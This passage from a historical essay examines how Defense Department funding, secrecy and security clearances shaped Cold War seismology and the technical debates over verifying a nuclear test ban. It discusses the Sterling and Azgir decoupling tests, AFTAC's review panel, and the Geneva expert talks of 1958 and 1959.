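Ten years later, in 1976, the Soviet Union tried something similar with a much larger bomb at Azgir in Kazakhstan. It set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 meters across, left by a 64-kiloton explosion in 1971. The second explosion had about a seventh of the yield of the first, but its magnitude was two units lower, so its waves were only a hundredth as strong. After allowing for the difference in yield, the cavity weakened the waves by a factor of 12 to 15. The bomb was too big for full decoupling in a cavity of that size, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

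| | Yield (kilotons) | Comparison | Decoupling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND estimate | 1.7 | salt cavity, packed shot in tuff | about 300 |
| Calculation just before Sterling | 0.38 | both in salt | about 125 |
| Sterling, measured | 0.38 | both in salt | about 72 |
| Azgir, measured | 8–10 | both in salt | 12–15 |

RAND's figure of 300 and the measured 72 describe different things, so it would be unfair to say that RAND exaggerated fourfold. The comparable prediction for Sterling was 125, about 70 percent too high. The National Research Council committee thinks such calculations were wrong because salt near a cavity behaves differently after a nuclear shock than it does in a laboratory.

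The scarcity of decoupling experiments after Sterling is more suspicious, because opponents of a ban could benefit from an objection that nobody had settled. They kept citing decoupling for decades as one of the main obstacles to verification, yet by 2012 the world's data on it still came only from Sterling, Azgir and a small American explosion from 1985 whose decoupling factor is uncertain. The committee called this surprising. The United States had not considered such experiments important enough to fund, except at very small yields.

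There are also innocent explanations for the lack of later tests. A larger test would have needed a very large cavity, and a successful one would have shown other countries how to cheat. Some of the pressure for an experiment came from inside the department, where DeNoyer, the Vela manager, wanted a ban and pushed for a test. The lack of tests fits the argument from patronage, but it does not show that anyone left the question open on purpose.

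### The historians' dispute

Historians have argued since the 1980s about what military money did to American science. Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* describes two opposed positions, both about physics. Forman held that physicists who did basic research for the military had only "the illusion of autonomy", and that American society used them far more than they used it. Daniel Kevles thought that working for the national security state had diversified physics, and that most physicists welcomed this work, especially after the Korean War began.

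The physicists' contentment does not really answer Forman, since people with an illusion of autonomy would also be content. But Forman's claim is hard to test, because nobody knows what physicists would have studied if someone else had funded them. The best evidence would come from cases where the sponsor and the scientists wanted different things.

Cases in which military money shaped research are easier to find in American oceanography, which Oreskes (2020) examines in *Science on a Mission*. The Navy wanted to know about the sea floor and the water its submarines traveled through, and cared much less about what lived there. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin, a Navy-funded submersible, to study giants of the deep sea. According to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*, scientists could have first glimpsed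 them much sooner than they did. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in a 2023 review of *Science on a Mission*, point out that the neglect of marine biology also discouraged research on the harm Navy technology did to marine life, a gap in knowledge that was convenient for the Navy.

Seismologists seem to have had fewer conflicts of this kind. Doel's survey of the historical literature, *Cold War and Earth Sciences* (2024), stresses that military priorities did not affect all the earth sciences equally. Barth's main study of seismology appeared in a 2003 special journal issue on the earth sciences in the Cold War. Doel says the papers in that issue explore, among other things, how earth scientists' experience differed from physicists' and how abundant funding affected which questions they thought most important. Barth had written in 1998 that the Defense Department's money transformed seismology from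 a small academic discipline into a large academic, industrial and military one.

That supports Forman's view on institutions. On the content of the research, Archambeau's answer to Barth was closer to Kevles's view. He thought seismology might be an exception to the story of militarized science, because nearly every basic problem in the field had some bearing on monitoring. The agencies' lists of fundable topics were very broad. Research on seismic sources (what happens where an earthquake or explosion begins) grew a great deal under Vela Uniform, and he credited that growth to scientists' own interests rather than guidance from Washington.

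He did remember one exception, when Romney and others at AFTAC discouraged him from a line of research that he was sure would succeed. He believed they had not looked into it properly. This is only his account, and sponsors often turn down promising ideas, but it is a specific case of officials steering a scientist away from a question about detection.

Oreskes gives a reason to be careful with recollections like these. Oceanographers often said that they had "painted their projects blue", or invented naval uses for research they wanted to do anyway. She argues that they did the reverse, and played down the Navy's purposes afterward. Archambeau said that seismologists dressed up their proposals too. He was open about the sponsor's role, and said that he and his classmates probably owed their degrees to Vela Uniform, but he could still have misjudged how he came to find certain problems interesting.

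Seismologists' use of the data is the strongest evidence of their scientific freedom. In 1967 Lynn Sykes used records from the WWSSN to study earthquakes on the fractures that cut across mid-ocean ridges. He found that the ground had slipped in the direction predicted by the new theory of sea-floor spreading, and this became one of the main pieces of evidence for plate tectonics. The study had no obvious use in monitoring a test ban. The Navy funded much of the oceanography relevant to plate tectonics, but it also classified data that oceanographers needed to discuss in public. Watkins and Ohnesorge list this secrecy among the barriers to the theory's acceptance. Both sponsors were military, so the seismologists' greater freedom had more to do with access to the data than with the source of the money.

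### Fear for contracts

Opinions that people kept to themselves are difficult to document. The best testimony is again Archambeau's. When he worked with Soviet scientists on monitoring, some of his former friends thought he was crazy, and he believed most of them were worried about their contracts. By his account, a seismologist who seemed disloyal to the national interest could lose funding. The fear was worst during the Reagan administration, when the joint work with the Soviets drew a lot of criticism and many seismologists stayed out of it.

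There are reasons to discount Archambeau's account a bit. He was guessing at the motives of people who disagreed with him, some of whom may simply have thought the project unwise. He was also describing a fear more than a series of canceled contracts, and he had a grievance because he had lost his place on an AFTAC review panel. But a fear can keep people quiet even if nobody acts on the threat. His account also seems plausible because a professor's contract often paid for his students as well.

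Archambeau recalled that most of his colleagues at Caltech leaned toward a test ban, though less strongly than he did. Yet he named only three people as the main advocates among seismologists in the mid-1970s: himself, Sykes and Jack Evernden. Either fear of losing contracts or scientists' ordinary reluctance to get involved in politics would explain why so few sympathetic seismologists became leading advocates.

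All three had benefited from defense money or worked on defense programs, so the money did not silence everyone. Not everyone at the agency was hostile to the advocates, either. Jack Ruina, ARPA's director from 1961 to 1963 (Barth 1998, *Oral history interview with Jack P. Ruina*), apparently credited Evernden with doing more to solve the detection problem than all of Vela Uniform, though Barth was recalling the remark from memory. Archambeau thought this was silly, because Evernden had built on work that Vela Uniform paid for.

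James Brune, another seismologist, objected to working on government contracts because he suspected that officials were misusing the research and did not really want to solve the problem. Archambeau thought there was some truth in this, but he denied that there was any conspiracy or that the government was trying to fail. He thought that many individual scientists were in no hurry to succeed. This suggests an incentive that the usual argument leaves out, since a seismologist who says he has solved the detection problem may lose his next grant, whatever his sponsor thinks of a test ban.

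Brune's complaint about misuse can also be correct even if every seismologist is honest. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) argue in *The politics of verification* that people misused technical arguments for political ends in the negotiations of 1982 to 1990. Princeton (2026) describes a 2026 talk by Paul Richards on a related problem, what happens when policy makers are hostile to a conclusion technical experts hold strongly. Changing who pays the seismologists would not prevent either problem.

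### Whether anyone bent a result

No clear case has come to light of a seismologist falsifying a finding to please the Defense Department. Archambeau, who criticized AFTAC harshly, accused Romney of using some of the science for political purposes, but that is closer to Brune's complaint than to a charge of fabricating data.

The most suggestive evidence comes from the talks of November and December 1959, when American and Soviet scientists looked at the same explosions and reached different answers. Barth describes the dispute from the verbatim records. Romney fitted the American measurements of magnitude and yield with

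M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes, and preferred

M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The American and Soviet formulas give the same magnitude for an explosion of about 45 kilotons. Below that, the Soviet formula gives a higher magnitude, by 0.55 of a magnitude unit at 1 kiloton, which makes small explosions easier to pick out. The Americans concluded that about 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists eventually put the number at 3,000.

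Part of the disagreement was about which readings to trust. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to drop two stations in southern California that reported much lower magnitudes than the others, and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from an explosion. He had a seismological reason for the second exclusion, since waves in that range are weak and erratic. Romney replied that the Americans had used all the data, and used it properly. Dropping the stations raised the average magnitude of one 22-kiloton explosion from 4.8 to 5.1.

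Each formula suited the government whose scientists proposed it, but later work did not vindicate either side. The relation for wet tuff in Nevada that Richards and Zavales cite gives a magnitude of 3.92 at 1 kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the American 3.65 and the Soviet 4.2. (The comparison is rough, because seismologists have since changed how they measure magnitude.)

Barth found that the Americans' instructions did not tell them to emphasize technical disagreement, and found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The Americans disagreed among themselves about the merits of a ban but agreed that the new data mattered. Every scientist's position matched his nationality, which also determined who paid him, so the effect of money in this episode cannot be distinguished from the effects of loyalty or mutual distrust.

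Romney's estimate of ambiguous earthquakes, the American magnitude formula and the decoupling calculations all erred in the same direction, making monitoring look harder than it turned out to be. But Romney worked for the Air Force, and RAND wrote its report for the Atomic Energy Commission. Both were inside the government or close to it, so their errors are weak evidence about university seismologists with grants. The errors may also have come from caution, since an Air Force analyst whose job is to catch every violation has good reason to assume the worst when he has only a few records.

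### What drug trials can and cannot add

Medical researchers can measure sponsorship effects in a way historians of seismology cannot, because there are thousands of drug trials, some with a sponsor that has a stake in the result and some without. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combines 75 papers that compared the two groups. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies favored a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first finding as moderate quality and for the second as low quality.

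On the standard checks, the sponsored studies were about as likely as the others to assign patients to treatments properly, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient received. However, their conclusions matched their own results less often. This weakens any defense of seismology based on the absence of known fraud, because a body of research can favor its sponsor even when the individual studies have no obvious faults.

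A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, looked at 409 trials that all had some industry funding. Results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The difference between trials analyzed only by company analysts and the rest was smaller and could have been due to chance.

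These numbers do not apply directly to Vela Uniform. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, explains that drug companies and their contractors usually design the trial, analyze the data and draft the article, as well as paying for it. About 70 to 75 percent of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms. A professor with an Air Force grant had much more control over his work. A drug company's interest is also simpler than the Defense Department's was, because the company wants its drug to succeed, while the department needed good monitoring even though many of its leaders disliked a ban.

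Work done closer to the government fits Sismondo's account of drug research better. One way companies get favorable results, according to Sismondo, is by carefully choosing what to compare a drug with. RAND's factor of 300 also depended on the choice of comparison, which was the Rainier test. RAND had a good reason for using Rainier, the only contained test available when it began the work, but a reader who saw only the number would not have known that the rock differed.

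Sismondo also describes how companies publish favorable trials and leave others unpublished. Researchers learned how widespread this was for antidepressants by comparing journal articles with the files that companies had submitted to drug regulators. Seismologists outside the government could not make the same comparison for AFTAC, because its files were classified.

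## Secret data and security clearances: who could check and who could speak

The US government was secretly monitoring foreign nuclear tests long before it paid for open research on how to detect them. Lizon's *Silencing the Bomb*, a review of Lynn Sykes's memoir of the same name, traces the monitoring to a classified program called "Long-Range Detection" in 1947. Vela Uniform, which funded open research, began in 1959. From then on, American explosion seismology included both secret and open research, and several of its leading figures did both.

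### What was secret and what was open

Most of the records from AFTAC's network were secret. *Vindication comes to scientist 60 years later*, Romano's article from AFTAC's public affairs office, describes the network as sensors in friendly countries that could detect underground and underwater disturbances.

The government also kept the yields of many of its tests secret, and did not even announce some of the underground tests it carried out after 1963. Outside seismologists needed known yields to correct for magnitude bias. Van Der Vink and Paine show how much a single announcement could tell them with the example of Longshot, an explosion the United States set off in Alaska in 1965. A formula based on tests in Nevada converted its magnitude to a yield of 300 kilotons, but the announced yield was 80. Anyone who knew both numbers could see that the Nevada formula would not work everywhere.

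The formula that officials used to estimate the yields of Soviet tests had the usual form, a + b log Y with a correction for bias, but the government classified its values of a and b too. If b is 0.81, as in the published relation for wet tuff in Nevada, raising a by 0.1 lowers every yield estimate by about a quarter. An outsider whose estimate for a Soviet test was a quarter below the official one could not tell whether the government had better seismograms or had just chosen a different constant.

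The most important open data were the seismograms of the WWSSN. In the American Institute of Physics' *Lynn Sykes* (1997), an interview with the historian Ronald Doel, Sykes recalls that before the network existed, a seismologist could spend years collecting the records of one earthquake from observatories around the world. John Hodgson, in Canada, tried to save time by sending observatories a questionnaire that asked whether the ground had first moved up or down. About a fifth of the answers were inconsistent with the others, and Sykes thought this was enough to make Hodgson mistake one kind of fault for another. With the WWSSN's films at Lamont, Sykes could read the seismograms himself and finish analyzing an earthquake in two or three days. Original records are much more useful than someone else's readings of them, but most outsiders had access to neither from AFTAC's network.

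The WWSSN's records were open to everyone, including the host countries, but the Americans did not tell the hosts the network's full surveillance purpose. They presented it as an advance in basic seismology, which it was, but the observatories that accepted free instruments might have wanted to know about the other use. The countries of the Eastern Bloc turned down invitations to join, and China, France and French-speaking Africa also stayed out. The network's newsletter, which went to readers all over the world, printed a map in every issue that showed no stations in the Soviet Union.

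| Material | Who could see it | What a seismologist needed it for |
|---|---|---|
| WWSSN seismograms | anyone | identifying events and measuring their magnitude |
| Montana array's event bulletin | anyone | finding small events |
| AFTAC network's records | mostly people with clearances | checking the government's own detections |
| Yields of US tests | anyone for some tests, people with clearances for the rest | relating magnitude to yield |
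| Official constants for Soviet yields | people with clearances | reproducing an official estimate |
| Closed testimony and some advisers' reports | people with clearances and members of Congress | learning what the government had heard |

With the open material, outsiders could find most sizable Soviet tests, measure their magnitudes and make their own yield estimates. They had much more trouble finding out how the government had arrived at a different estimate.

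### Why the Montana array was open

Harry Sonnemann managed the installation of Artemis, the Navy's secret submarine-tracking array near Bermuda, and of a similar but open array in Montana that Artemis had inspired. The same group at IBM built the signal processors for both, so the difference in secrecy had little to do with the technology.

Sonnemann told Barth that the Montana array was left unclassified partly for convenience, since secret data would have been extremely difficult to handle. Several organizations worked on copies of the recordings, and secrecy would have meant clearing all the staff who did so and protecting the telephone lines that carried the signals. Secrecy would also have made it harder to work with the Norwegians, Swedes, Danes, British, Australians and Japanese, all of whom were interested.

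The other reason was that Washington wanted Moscow to know what the array could detect. The aim of monitoring a test ban is to stop countries from testing at all, and a government that knows it would probably be caught may decide that a secret test isn't worth the risk. The Navy, by contrast, is better off hiding where it can hear submarines, because a captain who knew would go somewhere else.

Sonnemann offered the second reason only as his belief about what the government wanted, but there is evidence of the array's openness besides his memory. The array detected almost every earthquake in the world down to about magnitude 4. Its operators published the locations in a regular bulletin, which other observatories compared with their own readings. AFTAC also processed some of the recordings, so some signals were used in both open and secret work.

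### Seeing the evidence and citing it

Ingram Academic's sales page for Sykes's memoir, *Silencing the Bomb*, claims that he and his colleagues were among the only people on earth who could say with certainty when and where a country had tested a bomb, and how large it was. AFTAC's analysts could also work this out, probably from better records, but they couldn't discuss their findings in public.

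Scientists without clearances could publish freely, but an official could always reply that secret data showed otherwise. This was very hard to answer because these scientists could not check whether it was true. Scientists with clearances could see the best evidence but could not cite it, so even those who knew the official was wrong could not explain why without breaking the law.

Officials could also criticize outsiders for lacking data without mentioning any secrets. In 1987 Robert Barker, who led the American side in talks on test limits, told the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" on which to base estimates of Soviet yields. He had a point, since most of their estimates relied on explosions in other countries. But Van Der Vink and Paine explain that the Threshold Treaty's original protocol had provided for an exchange of yields as soon as the two countries ratified it. The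 United States put off ratifying, and the exchange did not happen until June 1988, more than twelve years after the treaty's limit took effect. The United States was therefore partly responsible for the shortage Barker complained about, as was the Soviet Union, which could have published its yields at any time.

People who receive a clearance sign a non-disclosure agreement, which still binds them after they leave the job. Even with a clearance, they may see only the classified information they need for their work. Before publishing anything on a related subject, they normally submit it for prepublication review, in which officials are supposed to remove classified facts and leave opinions alone.

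Even if the reviewers do that, a scientist with a clearance is at a disadvantage in a public argument. She has to remember whether she learned each fact from a journal or from a classified file. When a colleague publishes a mistake, she may know the right number but be unable to say it. She might reasonably decide to avoid the argument and write about earthquakes instead.

Approval by security reviewers may not protect an author. The Center for Public Integrity (2014) reported the case of James Doyle, a Los Alamos employee who wrote an article criticizing the theories behind the nuclear arms race and defending President Obama's hope of a world without nuclear weapons. The laboratory's security staff reviewed the article and declared it unclassified. A few days after it appeared on the website of a London nonprofit group, two security investigators visited Doyle and told him it contained classified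 information. The laboratory docked his pay, withdrew his clearance and eventually fired him.

Doyle was not a seismologist, and his troubles came long after the Cold War disputes. Much of the story comes from him, and the laboratory may have had other reasons for firing him. One case cannot show how often such things happened. But if a laboratory can withdraw its approval after publication, a cautious employee has reason to worry about an unpopular article even when reviewers have cleared it.

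Charles Archambeau told Barth that most seismologists could not know what Carl Romney, the government's leading expert on seismic detection, was telling Congress, because his testimony was classified. Members of Congress could question Romney, but few of them knew much seismology, and they could not ask a professor who lacked a clearance to check the transcript.

In June 1988 a House committee discussed the Office of Technology Assessment's study of seismic monitoring at an open hearing. Witnesses for the Reagan administration called the study "flawed" but gave no technical reasons. The committee asked them to supply some for the record, and according to Van Der Vink and Paine they never did. The chairman complained in a foreword to the published transcript about "unsupportable and unsubstantiated charges". If the hearing had been closed, outside seismologists would not have known that the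 witnesses had attacked the study or that they had given no evidence for the attack.

### AFTAC's review panel

An agency with secret data can still get outside criticism if it gives some critics clearances. AFTAC had a six-member scientific review panel for this purpose, and Archambeau served on it for four or five years. This was a good solution in principle, because the members could see the classified records and had careers elsewhere. But the panel gave its conclusions to the agency it was reviewing, and most people who might have disagreed with them could not read them.

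The panel's best-known decision was in 1977, when it considered how AFTAC estimated Soviet yields. It agreed unanimously that AFTAC needed to correct for magnitude bias, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. Van Der Vink and Paine say the panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating any Soviet explosion. This was a defensible choice for an intelligence agency worried about missing a violation, but it made false accusations more likely, and seismology alone could not settle how to weigh those two risks.

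Archambeau remembered everyone on the panel but himself as giving AFTAC the results it wanted. The 1977 decision only partly supports him. A panel that did whatever AFTAC wanted would presumably not have voted for any correction, since that meant admitting AFTAC's earlier estimates were too high. But the panel stopped halfway, so AFTAC's estimates of Soviet yields stayed too high.

Archambeau said he wrote a classified report on what he thought AFTAC was doing wrong, including its part in the accusations that the Soviet Union had tested above 150 kilotons. He had to retrieve all the copies, and afterward he lost his place on the panel. The report went into the classified part of a congressional hearing. Several attempts to have it declassified failed, and it was still secret when he spoke to Barth in 1998. He wasn't sure he was free to name the other members of the panel.

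This account depends almost entirely on Archambeau's memory, and it survives as the interviewer's notes. He was vague about the date, which he put in the mid-1970s or early 1980s. He was also angry with AFTAC, and the agency might have described his departure differently. The report would presumably settle much of this, but outsiders could not read it. Secrecy either protected AFTAC from embarrassment or prevented it from defending itself, depending on whether Archambeau was right about the agency.

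His technical opinion has some support. Van Der Vink and Paine report that a series of reviews found no technical basis for the charge of Soviet violations. But they thank Archambeau for discussions and Sykes for reviewing their manuscript, so they were not working independently of AFTAC's critics. Paine also worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was suing the government over test data. The reviews they cite, mainly the Office of Technology Assessment study that Congress commissioned, are better evidence than their own verdict.

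### Evernden, Romney and Sykes

Jack Evernden and Carl Romney both trained as seismologists at Berkeley. For a few years in the 1960s, they both worked in the Defense Department on detecting nuclear tests, but they came to very different conclusions about it.

Evernden joined AFTAC in 1965, later moved to ARPA, and left the department in 1969. According to the catalogue summary of the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Jack F. Evernden* (1998), he came to believe that only a few seismologists were really trying to solve the detection problem, and that some people were trying to prevent a solution. He then became an outspoken supporter of a comprehensive ban and a critic of the department's work. When he and Sykes wrote their 1982 article arguing that a ban was verifiable, he knew AFTAC from the inside but presumably could not describe most of what he had seen there.

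Evernden charged that people were deliberately obstructing a solution. Archambeau, his friend and ally, denied that there was a conspiracy and thought AFTAC was merely plodding and uninterested in good results. Both men knew the agency and disliked how it worked, so Archambeau's milder version is probably safer to accept. Secrecy was also not the only reason people ignored Evernden. Archambeau thought other seismologists dismissed much of Evernden's work because he was in too much of a hurry to write it up carefully, and considered him brilliant but undisciplined, with a volcanic temper.

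Romney stayed in defense work, becoming assistant technical director of AFTAC and then deputy director of ARPA. The American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Carl Romney* (1998) covers his start in 1949 with an Air Force contractor developing ways to detect Soviet tests, and his central role in the 1958 and 1959 technical meetings with Soviet scientists.

Secrecy also limited what insiders could learn about their own work. When the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, Romney calculated its location and believed he was right to within 10 kilometers. Many other scientists doubted him. A U-2 spy plane later photographed the area (in 1956 at the earliest, when U-2s first crossed the Soviet Union), but the plane and its abilities were so secret that nobody would tell him the result. According to Romano, all he got was one sentence from the pilot: "The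 test was exactly where he expected it to be."

In 2012 AFTAC interviewed Romney for its history and asked what it could do for him in return. He asked about the 1953 test. Analysts collected the data and found that his estimated location was 10.34 kilometers from ground zero, 340 meters more than he had claimed. The story comes from AFTAC's publicists and is meant to be charming, but it also shows a drawback of secrecy. Seismologists improve their methods by comparing their estimates with the true values, and the government's leading seismologist had to wait almost sixty years for this comparison.

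Romney gave his own account in his memoir, *Detecting the Bomb* (2009), which describes how the United States built the seismic part of its detection system. It also explains how seismologists detect explosions and distinguish them from earthquakes, why the Soviet Union insisted that monitors did not need stations on its territory, and why the Americans vigorously disagreed. Archambeau gave Barth a much less flattering explanation for Romney's position, saying that Romney was a talented but cynical man who did not believe the detection problem had a solution and did not care whether anyone found one.

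Archambeau knew Romney well, but he could not know what Romney privately cared about. Barth, who had interviewed both men, called Romney's book the most comprehensive one on how seismology and test detection developed together. That comment, which appeared on the publisher's page, praises the book's coverage and doesn't settle who was right. Romney's official honors also don't show that he was simply telling opponents of a ban what they wanted to hear, since one came in 1980 under President Carter, who had begun his term by seeking a complete ban.

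According to Archambeau, Romney once thought Evernden might have all the answers and supported him, but they later fell out over technical questions and, mainly, politics. If this account is right, two seismologists with similar training and access to much of the same secret data disagreed about whether monitoring could work. In that case, the secret data must have been less decisive than officials implied when they used it to dismiss outside critics, and members of the public who believed either man were relying largely on his reputation.

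Sykes kept much more of his work in the open. In the late 1960s the government was planning nuclear tests at Amchitka Island in the Aleutians that were too large for Nevada, and it wanted Lamont to study earthquakes in the area. Sykes told the American Institute of Physics that he and his colleagues agreed to accept a grant for a general study of Aleutian earthquakes, but not to monitor the explosions. He settled these terms before the work began. A group from the Coast and Geodetic Survey monitored the explosions. Lamont's money came through the agency's ordinary research program, and the whole study was open.

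He also spent about a year and a half as a federal employee while working at Lamont. One benefit was that the government supplied Lamont with the WWSSN's films, and it kept supplying them after he left the federal payroll. His government job therefore gave him data he could use in public, which a job at AFTAC rarely did.

The Publishers Weekly review of his memoir, *Silencing the Bomb*, describes decades of work as a government adviser on nuclear agreements, starting with the Threshold Treaty talks in Moscow. He also often testified before Congress. Advising on the treaty presumably required a clearance, but his complaint about the two people who controlled the yield information suggests that it didn't give him access to everything. His public arguments were strong because other seismologists could check them against open records. Evernden and Archambeau also published open research, but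 their most damaging criticism of AFTAC was about what they had seen as insiders.

### How much of the secrecy was necessary

There were good reasons for some of the secrecy. AFTAC's sensors were in other countries, and a host government might have closed a station if its presence became public. A country that knew where every sensor was and how well it worked could look for where and when a small test was most likely to go undetected. Foreign weapons designers might also have learned something about American warheads from precise yields. These concerns didn't require the government to hide what the network found, but a detailed account of a detection often reveals something about the instruments used.

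Sonnemann's point about deterrence is a reason for openness, but a government that doesn't know what AFTAC can detect may be even more cautious than one that does. The United States could benefit from both effects by publishing the abilities of some stations and hiding those of the rest. Moscow would then know that American seismologists could detect at least a certain amount, but would have to guess how much more. Together, the Montana array and AFTAC's network had roughly this effect, whether or not anyone planned it.

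A good reason for classifying a and b is harder to find. Soviet officials knew the yields of their own tests and could measure the magnitudes, so they could work out the true relation themselves. The secret was how the US government interpreted the magnitudes. Knowing that might have helped the Soviets test slightly over the limit without being accused of it. But the Carter administration privately protested to Moscow about tests it thought were too large, and every protest gave the Soviets a clue about the American formula. They could probably reconstruct it more easily than American professors, who knew neither the private protests nor the Soviet yields.

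The U-2 was secret in the 1950s, but the Soviet Union shot one down in 1960 and put the pilot on trial. After that, it is hard to see what the United States gained by withholding the location of a 1953 Soviet explosion from Romney, especially since the Soviet government already knew it. Nobody seems to have decided to keep him waiting until 2012. Information usually stays secret until someone takes the trouble to release it, and the location was released only after Romney, by then almost 90, asked for it.

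Archambeau's report is harder to judge. It may have described AFTAC's instruments, in which case the government had good reason to withhold parts of it. But he was criticizing how AFTAC used its evidence, and the whole report probably did not need to stay secret for decades. An agency that decides what to release about its own mistakes has a conflict of interest. A reviewer from outside AFTAC could have removed the sensitive details and published the rest.

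The case for secrecy was weakest for the yields that the Soviet Union gave the United States in 1988, which covered five past tests and one that both countries had measured together. The Soviet government already knew these yields, so withholding them hid nothing from the country that the United States was monitoring. Washington still refused to release them, although American seismologists outside the government needed them to check the official formula.

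The Natural Resources Defense Council and a Philadelphia lawyers' group sued the Energy Department for the data under the Freedom of Information Act. The department said it could not release the yields without Soviet agreement and that the law did not require it to negotiate one. This concern was reasonable in general, since a country that publishes confidential information may be given less of it later. But the council's Thomas Cochran swore that Victor Karpov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, had told him in 1989 that the Soviet delegation had suggested publishing the data and the Americans had refused. A former US ambassador to the talks declared only that the two sides had never reached an agreement.

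The department objected, correctly, that Cochran's evidence was hearsay. It also argued that it did not have to disclose what it knew about the Soviet position, because that came from confidential diplomatic talks. Under this argument, the plaintiffs would have had to prove that Moscow had consented without using the records most likely to prove it. In 1991 the judge wrote that if the Soviet Union had already said it was willing to release the data, "nothing remains for the United States to negotiate". The Soviet Union then broke up, and the suit was dismissed.

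By then Soviet scientists had published other yields, in a 1989 article in the journal *Atomnaya Energiya* on 96 underground explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site. Van Der Vink and Paine compared four of these yields with estimates based on signals recorded by an array in Norway, and the estimates were all accurate to within about 30 percent. Four explosions are not many for testing a formula, and the six yields that the United States was withholding would have brought the total to ten.

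## Whether government-funded experts were seen as neutral

In August 1958, after a summer of meetings in Geneva, scientists from both sides of the Cold War reported that monitoring a test ban was technically possible. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, thought this conclusion more important because the Soviet experts agreed with it. Another round of talks ended in December 1959 without agreement. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, complained of "politically guided Soviet experts" and praised the "distinguished" Americans. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation on both occasions. In 1959 he still worked for the same government and still said that monitoring would work, but the Americans had changed their minds because of new data.

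### The hope for a purely technical answer

Khrushchev at first refused to hold technical talks because he suspected they were a way of delaying a ban and thought experts could not solve a political problem. Eisenhower would not negotiate until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system, and he wrote to Khrushchev in April 1958 that technical studies were "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. Richards and Zavales point out that the Soviets took this to mean that a treaty was coming and the experts would see to the formalities, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. So when American scientists later wanted to revise the 1958 findings, they thought they were correcting an estimate, but the Soviets thought the Americans were going back on a deal.

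Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted scientists and politicians to divide the work. According to a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* from June 1958, he told the American delegates that their task was purely technical and that Washington would decide whether a given system was good enough. This made sense, because a network that caught a cheat only half the time might still deter him, and seismologists have no special ability to judge whether it would. But Dulles did not expect the division to be clean. According to an earlier *Memorandum of Conversation*, from May, he told officials that the delegation would need considerable political guidance, although on June 10 he told reporters that he did not anticipate any.

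The scientists in Geneva could not avoid politics, because the number of stations a network needs depends on the smallest explosion it must identify. The American physicists Harold Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of RAND calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110. Sir William Penney, who led the British, suggested 160 to 170, which he thought would identify 90 percent of events at 5 kilotons. The conference adopted a version of his plan. Nothing in seismology makes 5 kilotons the right threshold, but it was presumably low enough for the Americans and required few enough stations for the Soviets.

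The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* describes the technical discussions as colored by politics throughout, and several of the technical agreements as reflecting Soviet political concessions. However, Herbert Scoville, a CIA official at the talks, called the argument over seismology "a real scientific difference of opinion" in *Extract of a Letter from Dr. Scoville to Mr. Andry*. He noted that the Soviets had brought data, though only from chemical explosions. Seismologists had few records to work from, which left plenty of room for honest disagreement.

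### Choosing delegates by their opinions

Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, wanted three distinguished American scientists as delegates because, according to *Memorandum by the Secretary of State's Staff Assistant (Boster)*, he believed an eminent American team would force the Soviets to send people of the same standing.

At the May meeting, officials discussed who should be chairman. General Alfred Starbird of the Atomic Energy Commission nominated two generals, one of the commission's members, and two laboratory directors, Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos and Ernest Lawrence of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, whose weapons branch was Livermore. Philip Farley of the State Department wanted to avoid "extremists" on a test ban. He thought a known supporter of a ban would be the safest choice politically, because if the talks failed, the Soviets could not claim that the chairman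 had doomed them from the start. Another official advised against anyone with a reputation as a "weaponeer".

The government ended up with Lawrence, who opposed a ban, Robert Bacher, who moderately supported one, and as chairman James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, whom Barth describes as "neutral", in quotation marks. Fisk also sat on the main advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that made the bombs. Those at the meeting were looking for a man without strong public opinions, and nobody seems to have objected to Fisk's committee role or asked who paid any of the candidates.

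The balance ended when Lawrence fell ill halfway through the conference and went home. This left the delegation without an opponent of a ban, although about a dozen physicists and seismologists were still there to advise it. Edward Teller later complained that the Americans had not made the limits of the proposed network clear enough. The Soviet government made less effort to look detached. Its delegation included a very senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

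### Instruments, magnitudes and earthquakes

In January 1959 the United States told the Soviets that the Hardtack II explosions had made monitoring look harder. The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter reported that people had questioned the timing and manner of the announcement, since negotiations were under way. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who worked with the president's science advisers, gave a more respectable motive in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe* (2005). He recalled that the advisers wanted to present the new information in Geneva because American scientists would lose credibility if it came out some other way. The Soviets refused to consider the information for months, but in November they sent their experts to a new meeting, Technical Working Group 2.

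The delegations arrived with different tasks. Senior American policymakers and Fisk had asked the scientists to update the estimates of what a network could detect, discuss improvements, find ways to tell earthquakes from explosions, and agree on criteria for inspections. Fedorov aimed to protect the 1958 report, which he treated as binding.

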